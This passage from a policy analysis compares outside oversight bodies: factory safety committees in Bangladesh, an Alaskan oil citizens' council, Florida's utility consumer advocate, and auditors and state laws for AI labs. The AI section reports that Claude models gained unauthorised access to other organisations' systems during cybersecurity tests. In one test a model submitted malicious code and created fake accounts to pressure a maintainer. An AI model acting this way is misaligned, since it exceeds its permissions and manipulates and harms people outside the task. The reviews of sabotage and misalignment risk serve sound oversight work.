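The committees did not speed up building repairs, which often needed large investments. Boudreau suggests that they may have needed more time, and some factories had little left to repair. The workers' limited power may also help explain the result. The committees met more often and passed on more information about dangers, but Boudreau found little evidence that workers gained bargaining power. Better information can lead a manager to buy gloves, but it may not be enough when the manager already knows about a building problem and doesn't want to pay for expensive repairs. A consultative committee at an AI lab might likewise get problems fixed when the fix is cheap, but fail to persuade executives to delay a profitable release.

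The gains came mainly from better-managed factories. In the other factories, the programme barely changed compliance, and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Boudreau suggests that these workers may have learned from a failed committee that their employer would not listen. Four to five months after the second visit, the safety improvement across all factories had halved and was no longer statistically significant, though compliance with the law persisted.

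Boudreau also found that at 13 of the 36 factories that had started the programme by her second visit, the Alliance had recorded a risk assessment that the committee had not carried out. In a couple of cases the factory had falsified the record. These errors are a reason to prefer independent checks, and Boudreau's carry extra weight because the Alliance helped to fund her study. They do not show that the Alliance's figures for building repairs were wrong, since those came from different inspections.

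Every factory in the experiment was already in the Alliance, and very few had a union. The study therefore measures what stronger committees add to a company-led programme. It does not show what would have happened if the Alliance had given unions seats on its board.

### What survived after 2018

The Alliance closed on schedule at the end of 2018. Twenty-two of its 29 members joined a successor, Nirapon, which planned to monitor 600 factories. *Brands commit to new garment factory safety scheme Nirapon* (Abdulla, 2019) describes Nirapon as voluntary.

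Over 190 brands signed a second Accord with the unions in 2018. Jenny Holdcroft, a union official quoted in the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Five years after Rana Plaza, the need for the Bangladesh Accord persists*, complained that brands outside it were getting "a free ride". The Accord also came under pressure to leave Bangladesh. A deal with the factory owners' association let it keep operating for 281 days, according to Just Style, and prepared for a local body, the RMG Sustainability Council, to take over its work. The council took over in June 2020.

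The new council has 18 directors, six each from brands, unions and factory owners, according to International Accord. The owners, who pay for most repairs, now have a third of the votes. Unions used to have as many votes as the companies but now have a third, so they can win a vote only with support from the brands or the owners. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, has pointed out that the council lacks the Accord's legal power to force brands to leave factories that fail to make repairs.

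The unions kept a binding contract with the brands, separate from the council. A new International Accord started in 2021 with 77 brands and had over 175 within a year. Since 2023 a further contract, the Bangladesh Safety Agreement, has covered the brands' duties in the country. The clearest advantage of giving outsiders a formal role may be that unions had a reason to demand renewal each time public attention faded and a contract ran out, while the Alliance's members had made commitments only to each other and could let their agreement end. The brands' reputations and a growing number of supply chain laws may also have helped keep the contracts going.

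By the end of June 2026, the council's inspectors had confirmed repairs for 81% of the 156,325 problems found at 1,773 factories, according to the International Accord's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The rate is slightly below the Accord's 84% in 2018, but inspectors have kept finding new problems, so the fall does not mean factories have become more dangerous.

The contract for Bangladesh had 246 signatory brands in August 2026, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. After an explosion at a textile factory near Dhaka in September, the International Accord acknowledged in its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* that hundreds of factories still had hazards to repair. The contract expires on 31 December 2026, and brands and unions were still preparing to negotiate its renewal when the statement was issued.

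## Seats for the affected public: Alaskan oil and Florida electricity

In Bangladesh, unions could speak for the people at risk because those people worked in the factories, but most people a company can harm or overcharge do not work for it. Residents of Alaska's coast gained a citizens' council that monitors the oil trade, and Florida's electricity customers gained a state lawyer who argues for lower prices. The Alaskan council has mostly pressed for safety measures that protect the whole coast. The Florida lawyer began making deals directly with the utilities, and at least one group of large customers made a deal without him.

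### A council that the oil industry pays for

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. It had loaded at Valdez, where Alyeska Pipeline Service Company runs the terminal for a group of oil companies. Steiner (1994) recounts that before the spill, a group from the town of Cordova had asked Alyeska to form a citizens' advisory group, and the company had refused. After the spill the oil companies changed Alyeska's management, and the new managers formed an advisory group.

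The group became the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC). According to PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*, the two sides signed an agreement in February 1990 that guarantees the council yearly funding, access to Alyeska's facilities and independence from the company. That August, Congress passed a law on such councils, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*. Congress modeled them on Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in the Shetland Islands where local communities already helped with oversight. It noted a widespread belief that industry and government staff had grown complacent before the spill, and hoped that involving local residents would prevent a return of that complacency.

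The council has 19 member organisations, according to PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025). They include towns in the spill area and groups representing fishing, aquaculture, tourism, recreation, conservation and Alaska Natives. Each organisation picks its own representative, and Alyeska has no seat. Government agencies such as the Coast Guard attend without a vote. Every morning Alyeska sends the council's staff one report on the tanker schedule and another on which large spill-response vessels are available. It also notifies the council whenever oil spills.

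By law, the council can only give advice and has no veto. The law normally requires a panel of industry and government representatives to give a citizens' council written reasons within five days of rejecting its advice. But the Prince William Sound council operates under an exception for groups that already had an industry contract. Under that exception, the reply requirement counts as met, so it is doubtful that anyone has to explain a rejection to this council.

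Relying on the industry for money could have compromised the council, as it compromised the pollution auditors in Gujarat. The main difference is that Alyeska cannot choose the council's members or replace it with a more lenient one. It also can't easily stop paying. If its contract with the council lapsed, the law's default rules would apply, and the government's approval of the companies' oil-spill plans would last only while they funded a council. A law could similarly make approval of AI labs' safety plans depend on the labs funding a public body.

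Alyeska still has some influence over the council through its funding. It can audit the council's compliance with the contract, and they renegotiate the funding every three years. The funding began at $2 million a year and had reached about $4.27 million by the 2025 financial year, which is little or no increase after inflation.

The council and Alyeska have also fought over what the money may pay for. In 2000 an arbitration panel agreed with Alyeska that the contract covered only tankers and the terminal, so the council could not use the company's money to review a spill plan for the pipeline. In 2004 the council commissioned a $25,000 study of the oil industry's profits. According to Nelson, in *Prince William Sound RCAC sues Alyeska*, the company objected that its profits had nothing to do with compliance with environmental law. The council replied that Alyeska had cited cost as a reason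 for not doing some projects, so the public needed to know what the company could afford. The following year the council took the dispute to court because it preferred an open hearing to private arbitration. The contract lets the council use Alyeska's money to sue the company only in disputes about the contract itself.

### The limits of advice

A dispute over storage tanks shows how slowly advice can work. The Valdez terminal has 14 large crude oil tanks surrounded by buried liners, which are supposed to keep spilled oil out of groundwater. Investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in the liners. In 2019 the council urged the state's environmental regulator to make sure the liners would work. The council then paid for research into ways to find holes without digging, and concluded that Alyeska would have to test at least 20% of the liners to be confident in the rest.

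Alyeska piloted an electrical test in 2024. The regulator then gave the company until November 2028 to finish the inspections, nine years after the council's recommendation. In August 2025 Alyeska announced that it would switch to flooding the liners with water. The council could hire engineers to assess each plan, but only the regulator could set a deadline.

The council's access has limits too. After a fire near one of the tanks in August 2023, it asked Alyeska and the state fire marshal for the investigation report. More than two years later, it had received nothing from either.

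The council has had more success when it could bring in others. After current and former Alyeska employees came to it with safety concerns, it commissioned a study by Billie Garde, which in 2023 described unacceptable safety risks at the terminal. Alyeska responded by paying for an outside audit, adding training and reviewing the maintenance it had put off. Alaska's two senators asked Congress's audit office to examine the government agencies that oversee the pipeline, and in 2025 the office recommended that the agencies clarify their roles. This account comes from the council's application to keep its official status, so the council has a reason to emphasise its successes, but the application also records the delays over the liners and the missing fire report.

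Busenberg (2000), in *Resources, political support, and citizen participation in environment policy*, used the council to test a common belief that citizens' groups achieve more when they have more money and technical help. The council had more of both than any other in the research literature, yet its proposals had mixed success. These resources helped the council make good arguments, but nobody was required to accept them.

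### Rival experts and joint research

The council and Alyeska have argued for decades about air pollution. Loading a tanker pushes out vapour that contains benzene, which can cause cancer. The question in the early 1990s was how much of the benzene Valdez residents breathed came from the terminal, since vehicles and other sources also emit it. The *Valdez air health study* tried to answer this by releasing a harmless tracer gas at the terminal and sampling the air around residents. The amount of tracer that reached a person indicated how much of the terminal's vapour reached them.

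According to PWSRCAC's *Valdez Air Quality & NESHAP OLD Project History*, the 1992 study led to a debate between the council and Alyeska. The two eventually agreed with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on requirements for pollution controls at the terminal, and by 1997 some of the loading berths had equipment to control vapour. The council had also pressed for controls at the plant that treats oily ballast water from tankers, but Alyeska did not install them during the 1990s.

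A newer dispute has stalled. Snow and ice broke vents on several oil tanks in 2022, and the council hired an expert to estimate how much vapour had escaped. Alyeska rejects the findings but, according to the council, has not said which parts it thinks are wrong. When neither side takes part in the other's study, each can doubt the other's expert indefinitely.

In the mid-1990s the shipping companies, the council, the Coast Guard and the state's environmental regulator tried a different approach to the risk of another tanker accident by forming a committee to direct a single study. The *Prince William Sound Risk Assessment* (1996) estimated that the safeguards in place by 1995 had removed about 75% of the risk that would exist without them. The most effective safeguard was the system of tugs that escort tankers. In the study's model, further measures could cut the frequency of accidents by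 another 68%.

New spending followed. Oil companies improved their safety management, and a more powerful tug, the Gulf Service, took up station at Hinchinbrook Entrance, where tankers leave the sound for the open sea. In 1977, a single ordinary tug had followed the first tanker at a distance and turned back partway. Under the later system, at least two powerful tugs accompany every loaded tanker through the sound, ready to help if it loses control. These tugs are close to a public good for the coast, because a tug that keeps a tanker off a reef protects every town and fishery at once.

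The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment and counted the involvement of all the parties among its strengths, but was "quite critical" of the study overall. The 75% is therefore better read as a figure that all the parties helped produce than as a precise measurement. Their involvement may have been enough to get the tug, since the companies could hardly dismiss a study they had helped direct.

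Having its own experts has also allowed the council to side with the industry. When Alyeska appealed against an EPA rule on hazardous air pollutants, the council hired a consulting firm to check the company's case. The firm found that the terminal's existing vapour system already worked better than the alternatives in the rule, according to PWSRCAC's *Council supports Alyeska's appeal to EPA*. The council then backed the appeal. Without independent advice, it would have had to trust Alyeska or oppose the company on principle.

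### Cook Inlet and the missing comparison

The 1990 law also provided for a council at Cook Inlet (CIRCAC), another Alaskan waterway that tankers use. It reserves seats for the same kinds of interest, but the towns represented include Anchorage, the state's largest city, and it monitors offshore oil facilities as well as tankers and terminals. CIRCAC describes its early years as tough. The law originally capped the industry's contribution there at $1 million a year, half the figure for Prince William Sound, and in 2014 Congress replaced the cap with a minimum of $1.4 million.

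It too turned to joint research. *Multi-stakeholder Marine Risk Assessments in Alaska* describes a study of spill risks in Cook Inlet that began in 2011 with a budget of $900,000. The council managed part of the money and helped direct the study with the Coast Guard and the state's environmental regulator. This suggests that a citizens' council can take part in joint research without a budget as big as the larger council's.

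Comparing the two councils cannot show whether having one makes oil transport safer, because both places have one. Comparing Prince William Sound before and after 1989 is also unreliable, because other things changed after the spill. The same law required better radar for tracking tankers, a warning light near the reef, stocks of clean-up equipment, trained crews and at least two practice exercises a year. The oil companies also had their own reasons to avoid another disaster. The best evidence for the council's influence therefore comes from particular decisions it took part in, such as the joint study, and even there it shared the credit with regulators and the industry.

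### Florida's lawyer for electricity customers

An electricity company usually faces no local competitor, so American states set the prices it may charge. In Florida the Public Service Commission sets them after a trial-like hearing where the company and other parties present evidence and question each other's witnesses. In 1974, with prices rising fast, the state created an Office of Public Counsel to represent the public in these cases. Other states did the same, and by 1994 at least 33 had a consumer advocate.

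A committee of the state legislature appoints the Public Counsel, who must be a lawyer. The office can urge the commission to open a case, obtain evidence from a company and challenge the commission's decisions. These rights go well beyond those of the Alaskan council. Littlechild (2006) reports in *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* that the office had about 15 staff and a budget of $2.5 million, while the commission had 386 authorised positions and about $27 million. The office hired consultants and expert witnesses for each case. Jack Shreve ran it for over 25 years.

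Shreve's office often skipped the trial and negotiated with a company directly. The two then asked the commission to approve their agreement, called a stipulation. Both sides can gain from this, even though the company wants higher prices and the office wants lower ones.

Suppose the company and its customers both expect the commission to order a price cut worth 60, and each would spend 3 on the hearing (the numbers are invented). A hearing would leave the company 63 worse off and the customers 57 better off, so both would prefer any agreed cut between those figures. Now suppose the company also wants a more flexible way of accounting for its costs, which is worth 10 to the company and would cost customers 4. If the settlement included this change, the company would accept a cut of up to 73, and customers would do better than at a hearing with any cut above 61. A settlement at 67 would give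 customers a larger cut than the commission would have ordered, and after the accounting change they would be 63 better off, compared with 57 from a hearing.

Littlechild's records cover more than 300 cases about telephone, gas and electricity companies. Between 1976 and 2002, the Public Counsel settled over 30% of earnings reviews, in which the commission examines whether a company is making too much money, but only 5% of other cases. This is probably because an official who represents customers gets little credit for agreeing to a price rise.

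The settlements accounted for over three quarters of the price reductions from earnings reviews, and for more than 95% of them between 1976 and 1986. The average reduction was seven times as large with a settlement as without. The Public Counsel may have concentrated on the biggest companies and the strongest cases, so negotiation may not explain the whole difference. In the few settlements that raised prices, companies typically got about a third of the increase they had asked for, compared with about half when the commission decided.

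Littlechild (2009), in *The bird in hand*, concludes that settlements largely replaced trials for Florida's electricity companies and lowered their revenues by over $3 billion. He judges that without settlements these cuts would have been smaller or come later. In return the companies got more flexible accounting, as in the invented example, and commitments from the other parties that the commission had no power to impose. The settlements also moved Florida from limits on profits towards prices fixed for several years, with companies and customers sharing any extra revenue.

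### Customers who made their own deals

A settlement only has to satisfy the people who sign it. If the company and one group of customers can both gain by moving costs to a group that isn't part of the settlement, they have a reason to do so even when that group loses more than they gain.

Florida Power & Light, the state's largest electricity company, reached a deal with some of its largest customers, including hospitals and military bases, while asking for a price rise. J.R. Kelly, the Public Counsel at the time, was not part of the deal and objected that it would shift $50 million of costs from those customers to households and small businesses, according to Utility Dive. The company replied that savings on fuel would offset most of the increase. Kelly was arguing his own side of the case, so his figure may be high, but the deal did take the form of a private arrangement that benefited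 the customers who joined it. Their right to take part in the case had given these large customers a way to bargain for themselves.

Kelly faced a similar complaint in 2013, when he signed a settlement with Duke Energy Florida and a group representing shops. The company had closed one nuclear plant and never built another, and customers were still paying for both. WFSU (2013) reported that several other consumer advocates asked the commission to delay its decision and hear from more of the people who would pay. Kelly, a single official, had to speak for millions of customers who might have disagreed about what to accept.

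Advocates elsewhere may also favour large customers. Littlechild summarises research by Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller on American states in the 1980s. They found that in states with a consumer advocate, regulators allowed companies lower profits and companies were less likely to ask for a new price review. But they argued that industrial users influenced advocates more than households did, and linked advocates to relatively lower industrial prices. A factory with a large electricity bill has more reason than a household to hire lawyers and lobby the advocate, so households face a free-rider problem of their own.

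Future customers have even less influence. *A study of the negotiated-settlement practice in regulation* used Florida's settlements to estimate what each side was trying to achieve. Both the advocate and the company gave more weight to the immediate price change than to its later effects on customers' prices and the company's revenue. Negotiators with these priorities would probably undervalue safety work too, because it costs money now and prevents losses later. The Florida research measured prices and profits, so it is not known whether the cuts came at the expense of maintenance.

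### Why Alaska got tugs and Florida got deals

The most obvious reason is that the two bargained over different things. A tug that protects Cordova's fishing boats also protects Kodiak's, but a company can easily cut prices for hospitals and raise them for households. Florida's commission deals mainly with prices, so the advocate there would have ended up bargaining over money whatever his powers. In Alaska, the contract ties the council's work to the effects of the terminal and tankers, so its members have less room to ask for something else.

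Alyeska pays about 350 local vessels, many of them fishing boats, to be ready to help in a spill. In 2023 a new Coast Guard inspection requirement threatened to exclude many of these boats, and the council began working with Alyeska and others on an exemption. The council said the region could not respond well to a spill without them, which is plausible. But fishermen have a seat on the council, and some of them earn money from the programme. The spending can therefore make the whole coast safer and also be a private arrangement that benefits the people it pays.

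The representatives also differed in bargaining power. Florida's Public Counsel could force a company into a costly trial with an uncertain result, so his signature was very valuable to it. The Alaskan council cannot block a permit or stop a tanker. That weakness left it waiting years for the liner tests, but it also gives the oil companies little reason to seek its consent with favours. A veto would probably speed up repairs, but it would also make each member's vote more valuable to the industry.

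The number of representatives may also have mattered. In Florida a company could settle with one official, whereas a majority of the Alaskan council is ten of its 19 members. This loosely fits Lizzeri and Persico's argument that favours become less effective when more people have to be won over. The fit is only loose because the council has no veto, so companies do not have to win it over.

The two publics have different interests in safety. Florida's customers pay for whatever their electricity company spends, so an advocate who wins a lower bill has done what they want, much like the councillors whom poor ratepayers elected in English towns. Alaska's coastal residents would suffer most from a spill, but the oil companies pay for the tugs, so residents, like the Accord's voters in Bangladesh, have little reason to limit spending on safety.

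Both bodies had independent experts, so having experts does not explain the contrast. Expertise made each body more effective at pursuing the goal it already had. The Public Counsel used his experts to win better prices, and the council used its own to argue for better equipment.

A public body with a say over an AI lab could bargain over both kinds of benefit. A delayed release or better protection against theft helps everyone, but the lab could also offer early access to a model, free use or research grants to the organisations that hold the seats. A charter could reduce the risk of these side deals by spreading the votes among many organisations and forbidding members to take anything from the lab beyond the body's guaranteed funding.

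## Auditors and regulators at AI labs since 2023

A contract guarantees Alaska's citizens' council money and access, and the oil company cannot replace the council with a friendlier body. Outside reviewers of AI labs started with much less security, because each lab decided whether to let them in. Since 2025, three American states have passed laws that make labs disclose more, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Anthropic has given one reviewer more access than any of these laws requires.

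### Reviews by invitation

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), when labs share private information with outsiders, they usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. The lab can strongly influence when the review happens, what it covers and what the reviewer publishes.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic several times. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own. METR checked the argument using drafts the company supplied. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that examined the risks from AI agents they use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February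 to March 2026)*. The pilot comes close to a shared safety programme among four rivals, but each company had volunteered.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the company's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The company had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release suggested that the model could not do such work. METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report.

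In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto publication of the review. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

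Anthropic removed nothing from this review, so a lab with a veto does not always use it to suppress criticism. But readers cannot tell how often labs block a review altogether. For example, if a lab commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three most critical, the other seven could all be accurate and still give too favourable a picture of the lab.

### Evaluators inside the lab

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, these evaluators would check that labs follow their safety commitments, report incidents and assess how models behave. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access.

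Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

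METR no longer needs permission to publish, but Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly disagree with them. METR had to bargain for such terms. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without the company's approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest tier.

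METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on deeper access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's accompanying study estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down, so readers cannot check all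 of METR's reasoning.

Anthropic has compared this arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, according to UA.News, a Ukrainian outlet summarising a TechCrunch report. The arrangement is weaker than the comparison suggests, because a bank examiner works for an agency with legal powers over the bank, while METR's access depends on an agreement with the company it examines.

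Who pays the evaluators, which mattered so much in Gujarat, is also unsettled. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, though David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, is much less independent. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic says long-term funding should come from a common pool or from governments. A pool would resemble the fund that paid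 Gujarat's auditors, but the labs would also have to give up choosing their evaluators.

In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to working with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and each company keeps considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they tell the public. It did little to reduce rivalry between the labs. After the signing, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled the remark better.

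### What the state laws require

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, New York passed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' briefings, all three apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use, so a lab cannot avoid them by moving its offices.

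All three laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and to report serious incidents. They also bar developers from punishing staff who raise safety concerns. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that because companies have most of the expertise, the state lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are common in a small field, but they make it harder to keep overseers separate from labs.

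Illinois goes further by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have a yearly audit from 1 January 2028. The threshold spares small firms the cost. Auditors must examine the models' risks and the measures taken against those risks, and neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other. The lab must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report and give the full version to the state's emergency management agency or attorney general on request. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from a lab that breaks the law.

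The law firm's briefing advises developers to start identifying qualified evaluators, which suggests that labs will choose their own. If so, Illinois will still allow the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits, although it will have banned another. State officials could reduce the problem by asking for the full reports and having someone repeat a sample of the tests.

People at risk gain very little under the Illinois act. Developers must give the public a way to contact them, and anyone can report a serious incident to the state. But private citizens cannot sue to enforce the act, except for its whistleblower protections, and they have no formal role in questioning auditors or labs.

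California has regulated AI auditors but does not require any audits. AB 1405 and SB 813, both signed in September 2026, set up a compulsory register and a voluntary higher credential for auditors, according to Mondaq. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. They may not review their own earlier work, have interests that would impair their judgement, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must state whether the company followed its own safety standards and list remedies for any faults.

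SB 813 gives companies a financial reason to get an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI model, having had an audit is relevant to the case, though not conclusive. Suppose a lab expects to pay 100 in damages and an audit would reduce that by 10 (these numbers are invented). The lab would pay up to 10 for the audit. A lenient audit would save it just as much unless the court could tell the difference, and would require fewer fixes. The law's value therefore depends heavily on how strictly California awards its credential. The state must publish the criteria by May 2027.

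Days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to move faster and gave them until 16 November to recommend whether California should place auditors inside the labs, have those auditors verify the labs' risk assessments, and require a government-verified "kill switch" for the most powerful models. The kill switch could let outsiders stop a danger instead of only knowing about it.

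Legal duties can also lead labs to promise less. OpenAI, which endorsed the Illinois law, has a legal framework that is narrower than its older voluntary one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic wrote a weaker framework alongside its own scaling policy. Calvin says the new framework contains nothing binding on models the company uses internally. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

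### The federal bill

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. The main proposal on catastrophic risk is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a bipartisan bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July. It would require independent audits, risk-management plans and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

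Under the bill, the government would license competing organisations to verify that labs had adequately reduced catastrophic risks, and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model of oversight, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent.

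The bill's effect on state law has been harder to agree on. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, released a summary of a new version that would leave stronger state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still not public.

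The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers but have not settled on an approach to AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

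Unlike factory owners in Gujarat, large labs have not fought compulsory audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supported parts of the bill in September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement of this kind. A lab may support audits because it wants its rivals to face them too. It may also accept them in exchange for escaping stricter state laws, a trade that the bill's July version offered and its November version largely removes.

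Amodei went further in June 2026, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that an outside body should test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. He wanted government to be able to block the release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can with an unsafe aircraft. He also wanted protection against officials using this power to favour or punish particular companies. Calvin later complained that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model and would override significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

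### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation, including its security and decision-making. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out any significant deception by the company.

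In January 2026 they judged that the best existing practice reached only the first level. They recommend that level as a minimum for all advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading labs. METR's team inside Anthropic appears to have much of the access that the second level calls for. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so an auditor cannot currently rule out that a determined lab is hiding something important.

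They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work or influence if labs adopted the proposals. That interest makes the paper's candour about the limits of current audits more persuasive.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready for it. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She argues that an auditor needs a clear claim to verify, and that companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI. They report results on tests of model behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. She therefore wants labs to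 publish the underlying evidence so that many researchers can argue about it. That would bring in more critics than an audit by six people, though some of the evidence would also help criminals and competitors.

### Who can stop a release?

The arrangements differ greatly in how much outsiders can learn, but hardly at all in what they can decide.

| Arrangement | Basis | What outsiders gain | Power to stop a release |
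|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Private information and a right to publish, subject to redactions | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Access on terms that each company negotiates | None |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | State law | Published frameworks and incident reports | None |
| SB 315, from 2028 | State law | Yearly audits, with a summary for the public | None, but the state can seek penalties |
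| SB 813 and AB 1405 | State law | Standards for auditors, with no duty to hire one | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Reviews by licensed verifiers | Apparently only when catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's June proposal | Essay | Compulsory testing by an outside body | Yes, for the government |

The arrangements already in force or signed into law mostly provide the weakest form of voice, a right to information. Lizzeri and Persico's argument concerns people whose support a politician has to win, but a lab does not need an auditor's support to release a model. Under these arrangements, k, the number of outsiders whose consent the lab needs, remains zero. They can therefore show whether better information makes labs more careful, but not whether a wider vote would turn labs away from private arrangements.

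### What outsiders have changed

The clearest change came while Anthropic was preparing for a review by METR, before the review had started. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the scan had missed and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

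By Anthropic's own account, staff discovered the gap because someone else was about to look at the same records. This is a small example of what the repeat checks did in Gujarat. The larger search also relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so it could have missed anything Claude tends to overlook.

METR's reviews have changed documents too. In March 2026, METR (2026) assessed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the company to update the public version to match the second. These corrections help readers judge the risk, but a better report makes the model safer only if someone acts on it.

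Government testers have found dangerous behaviour themselves. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Its testers had left the model connected to the internet with its cybersecurity safeguards off, which shows that outside testing can itself create risks.

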